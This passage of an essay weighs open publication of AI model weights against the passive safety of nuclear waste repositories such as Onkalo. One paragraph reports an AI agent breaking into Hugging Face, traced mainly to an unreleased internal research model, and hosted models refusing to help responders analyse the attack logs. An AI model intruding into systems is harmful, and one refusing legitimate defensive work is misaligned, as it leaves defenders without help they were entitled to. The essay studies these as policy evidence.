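With Commey's illustrative values of 2.5 for *d* and 0.95 for *a*, a one-year trial gives defenders a 70 per cent chance. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access, and a trial of that length gives defenders about a 7 per cent chance on the same values. Even this overstates their chance, because the formula assumes that only chosen defenders have early access, and Moonshot's hosted service was not limited to defenders.

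If a developer learns after publication that a model is too dangerous, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by the wider community of companies and users. Stopping a repository halfway leaves most of the fuel in storage, but there is no equivalent step for a model that is already public.

### People who try to defeat the barriers

Corrosion measured in a laboratory is some guide to corrosion in a thousand years. The failure of today's attacks on a model is weak evidence about next year's, because attackers, unlike groundwater, look for weak points in the safeguards and can tell each other what they find. This difference seems the best reason to doubt that developers can show an open model to be safe in the way SKB tries to show that a repository is.

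But spent fuel attracts people too. Posiva's communications manager told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the plan is to leave no sign of Onkalo, so that nobody would know it was there. That might deter a casual digger, but not a government that wanted the plutonium and had the records. International safeguards will continue after closure, so Finland and Sweden do not rely on the barriers alone to stop such a government.

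A closed repository is passively safe against water and corrosion, but people still have to monitor it for deliberate misuse, and Onkalo's planners provided for this. Misuse of an open model is the same kind of danger, so Onkalo is a weak precedent for leaving it unmonitored.

The comparison is closer for accidents. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to every product built on it. A developer can test for these problems before release, and nobody is trying to make the tests fail. But the developer still cannot repair copies after release.

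### How long the danger lasts and who has to guard against it

The difference in timescale may also favour open release. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, whereas a model that is dangerous in 2026 may matter little in 2036. This could be because defences have improved, or because people have more capable models and the old one adds nothing. Only better defences would make people safer. If newer models are the reason, the old one matters little because more dangerous ones are available.

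Withholding weights also depends on institutions, a dependence that passive safety was meant to avoid. A company has to protect the weights from thieves and its own staff, monitor its users and stay in business. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get something similar another way. A state agency might steal the weights, or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, while a small hospital has to wait. In Commey's model, restriction gives capable attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

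Defenders can be hampered when hosted models refuse to help them. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial hosted models it tried refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. OpenAI later found that the intrusion was mainly the work of an internal research model it had never released, so keeping a model inside a company does not guarantee safety either. As Commey rightly notes, this does not show that public release would have prevented the attack.

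Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3 per cent when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, and fell to 7.7 per cent with narrower ranges. These percentages don't measure how often each policy is right in practice, but they do show that irreversibility alone is not enough to rule out publishing, since the model already includes it as a disadvantage of publishing.

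Keeping weights secret relies on institutions, but this is a better argument against keeping them secret forever than against delaying their release. Belgian researchers thought a repository could stay open for about 100 years, but wanted a limit because a major change in society might lead people to abandon it. Onkalo will be open for about as long. By these standards, guarding a model for a few years while others improve their defences is a modest demand on a company.

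Safety also still depends on institutions after a model is published. Software companies have to fix flaws, hospitals have to install the fixes, and DNA manufacturers have to check their orders, in every country where somebody might use the model. Publishing a dangerous model therefore creates safety work for more people, whereas closing a repository removes most of the safety work left to later generations. Deleting the weights would be more like closing a repository, because nobody would have to guard them. But the developer would lose whatever good the model could have done, and another company might train an equivalent within months.
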